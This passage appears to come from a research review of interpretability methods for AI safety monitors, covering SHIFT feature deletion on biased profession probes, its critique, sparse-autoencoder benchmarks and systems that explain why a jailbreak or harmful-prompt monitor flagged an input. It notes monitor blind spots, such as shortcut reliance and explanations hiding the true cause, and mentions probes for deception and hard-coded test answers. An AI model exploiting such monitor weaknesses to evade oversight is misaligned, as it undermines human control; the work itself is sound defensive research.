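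A developer can also try to reduce a probe's reliance on shortcuts without finding them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes favour directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions carry the true signal. Whitening removes that bias by making the activations vary equally in all directions. It made probes more robust on synthetic data and on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. It needs no dictionary or shortcut labels, so it would be a useful baseline for any repair that uses features.

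### Deleting features by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report the most successful repair in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method they call SHIFT. They tested it on a classifier that identifies a person's profession from a short professional biography. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

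The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had dictionaries for several components of each layer. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and found 67 features that mattered. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, mostly because they concerned gender, and set those to zero inside the model. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

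The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched each person's profession and gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
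| After deleting them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues used no labels that separated gender from profession. For comparison, they used such labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. Deleting those also gave 88.5% accuracy, but only 62.9% for the worst group. They couldn't run the method on individual neurons because almost none were interpretable.

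Retraining could easily have undone the repair. Gender still predicted the labels in the biased data, so the classifier could have learned to use it again if enough information about it had remained. Accuracy rose instead, which suggests that the deletions removed most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use. SHIFT also avoids a weakness of feature probes, which lose whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. It deletes features inside the model, and the classifier then uses the resulting activations, which still contain that information.

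A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task is too easy to be evidence that features are useful. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on what was left. The probe's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, which matches SHIFT after retraining.

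The post also shows that SHIFT itself depends largely on such words. Ten of the 55 features belong to the model's first step, which converts each token into a vector without using context. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

However, whether word deletion matches SHIFT depends on the layer. Word deletion reached 93.7% with a probe at layer 1, but only 86.5% at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used. A developer with only biased data would have no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better.

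A commenter on the post accepted its main criticism and worried that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. The commenter added that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas a developer who deletes words must already know about it. This difference matters for a monitor because, although deleting pronouns is an obvious fix for gender, no list of words would remove an academic style or a labelling habit specific to one dataset.

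Follow-up work has mostly used SHIFT to compare dictionaries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the method and added Amazon reviews as a second dataset. The resulting benchmark scores a dictionary by how much a biased classifier improves when the features for a known shortcut are deleted. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses it to evaluate a new way of training autoencoders. The benchmark measures how cleanly a dictionary separates two concepts, but not whether anyone would have noticed the shortcut.

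*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a change to autoencoder training that mostly improved scores on this benchmark. It also helped feature probes on out-of-distribution data, though probes on raw activations still did better there. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster alternative to SHIFT that needs fewer features. The paper uses the same biographies, so it doesn't show whether the approach works where deleting words fails. The post's author suggests trying SHIFT on deception probes, which have to rely on something more abstract than individual words.

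### Detecting with activations and explaining with features

Even if deleting features rarely makes a monitor more robust, an operator can still use the features to explain its outputs. Bricken and colleagues tried to make the whole monitor readable by training small decision trees on features. The simplest tree used only three features, all clearly related to dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so the team recommends them only where being easy to understand matters more than performance.

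Fomin keeps the full feature probe but changes how he explains its scores. He multiplies each feature's contribution to the score, z_j·w_j, by its retention score r_j, so that shortcuts rank lower in the explanation. In the ARIA example, the feature for non-English or encoded text contributed 10.8 to the score of an English prompt. With a retention score of 0.1, its adjusted contribution would be about 1.1, below the 3.2 from the feature for chemicals and explosives.

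The adjustment changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. Retention scores averaged 0.265 for the features it moved down and 0.990 for those it moved up. Multiplying by retention almost guarantees that result, and Fomin hasn't yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful. The monitor still added the full 10.8 to the score, although the new list may look more sensible. Someone investigating a false alarm would need the original list, because the adjusted one can hide the shortcut that caused it.

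Rahman proposes a design called InterpGuard that uses both representations. An activation probe decides whether to flag a prompt. For flagged prompts only, a sparse autoencoder then converts the activations into features, and the system looks up public descriptions of the most active ones. The reviewer sees a list of concepts, and anything the autoencoder fails to capture doesn't affect the decision to flag. This also saves computation, since most prompts never go through the autoencoder.

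Rahman's tests support the detection stage better than the explanation stage. Detection reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For the explanations, Rahman reports that 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features, but gives no figure for harmless prompts. If one in ten commonly active features had a safety-related description, ten chosen at random would include at least one 65% of the time. Harmless prompts about dangerous subjects would probably have such features too, and those are the prompts a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake.

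Rahman also reports no check that the listed features influenced the verdict. The activation probe doesn't use feature values, so it could flag a prompt because of its formatting while the list shows "weapons". Splitting the probe's score into the part due to each feature and the part due to the residual would reveal such a mismatch. If the features contributed 1 to a score of 4 and the residual contributed 3, the reviewer would know that the listed concepts accounted for only a quarter of the score. In practice, the residual supplied 74% of the margin for the probe that detects hard-coded test answers.
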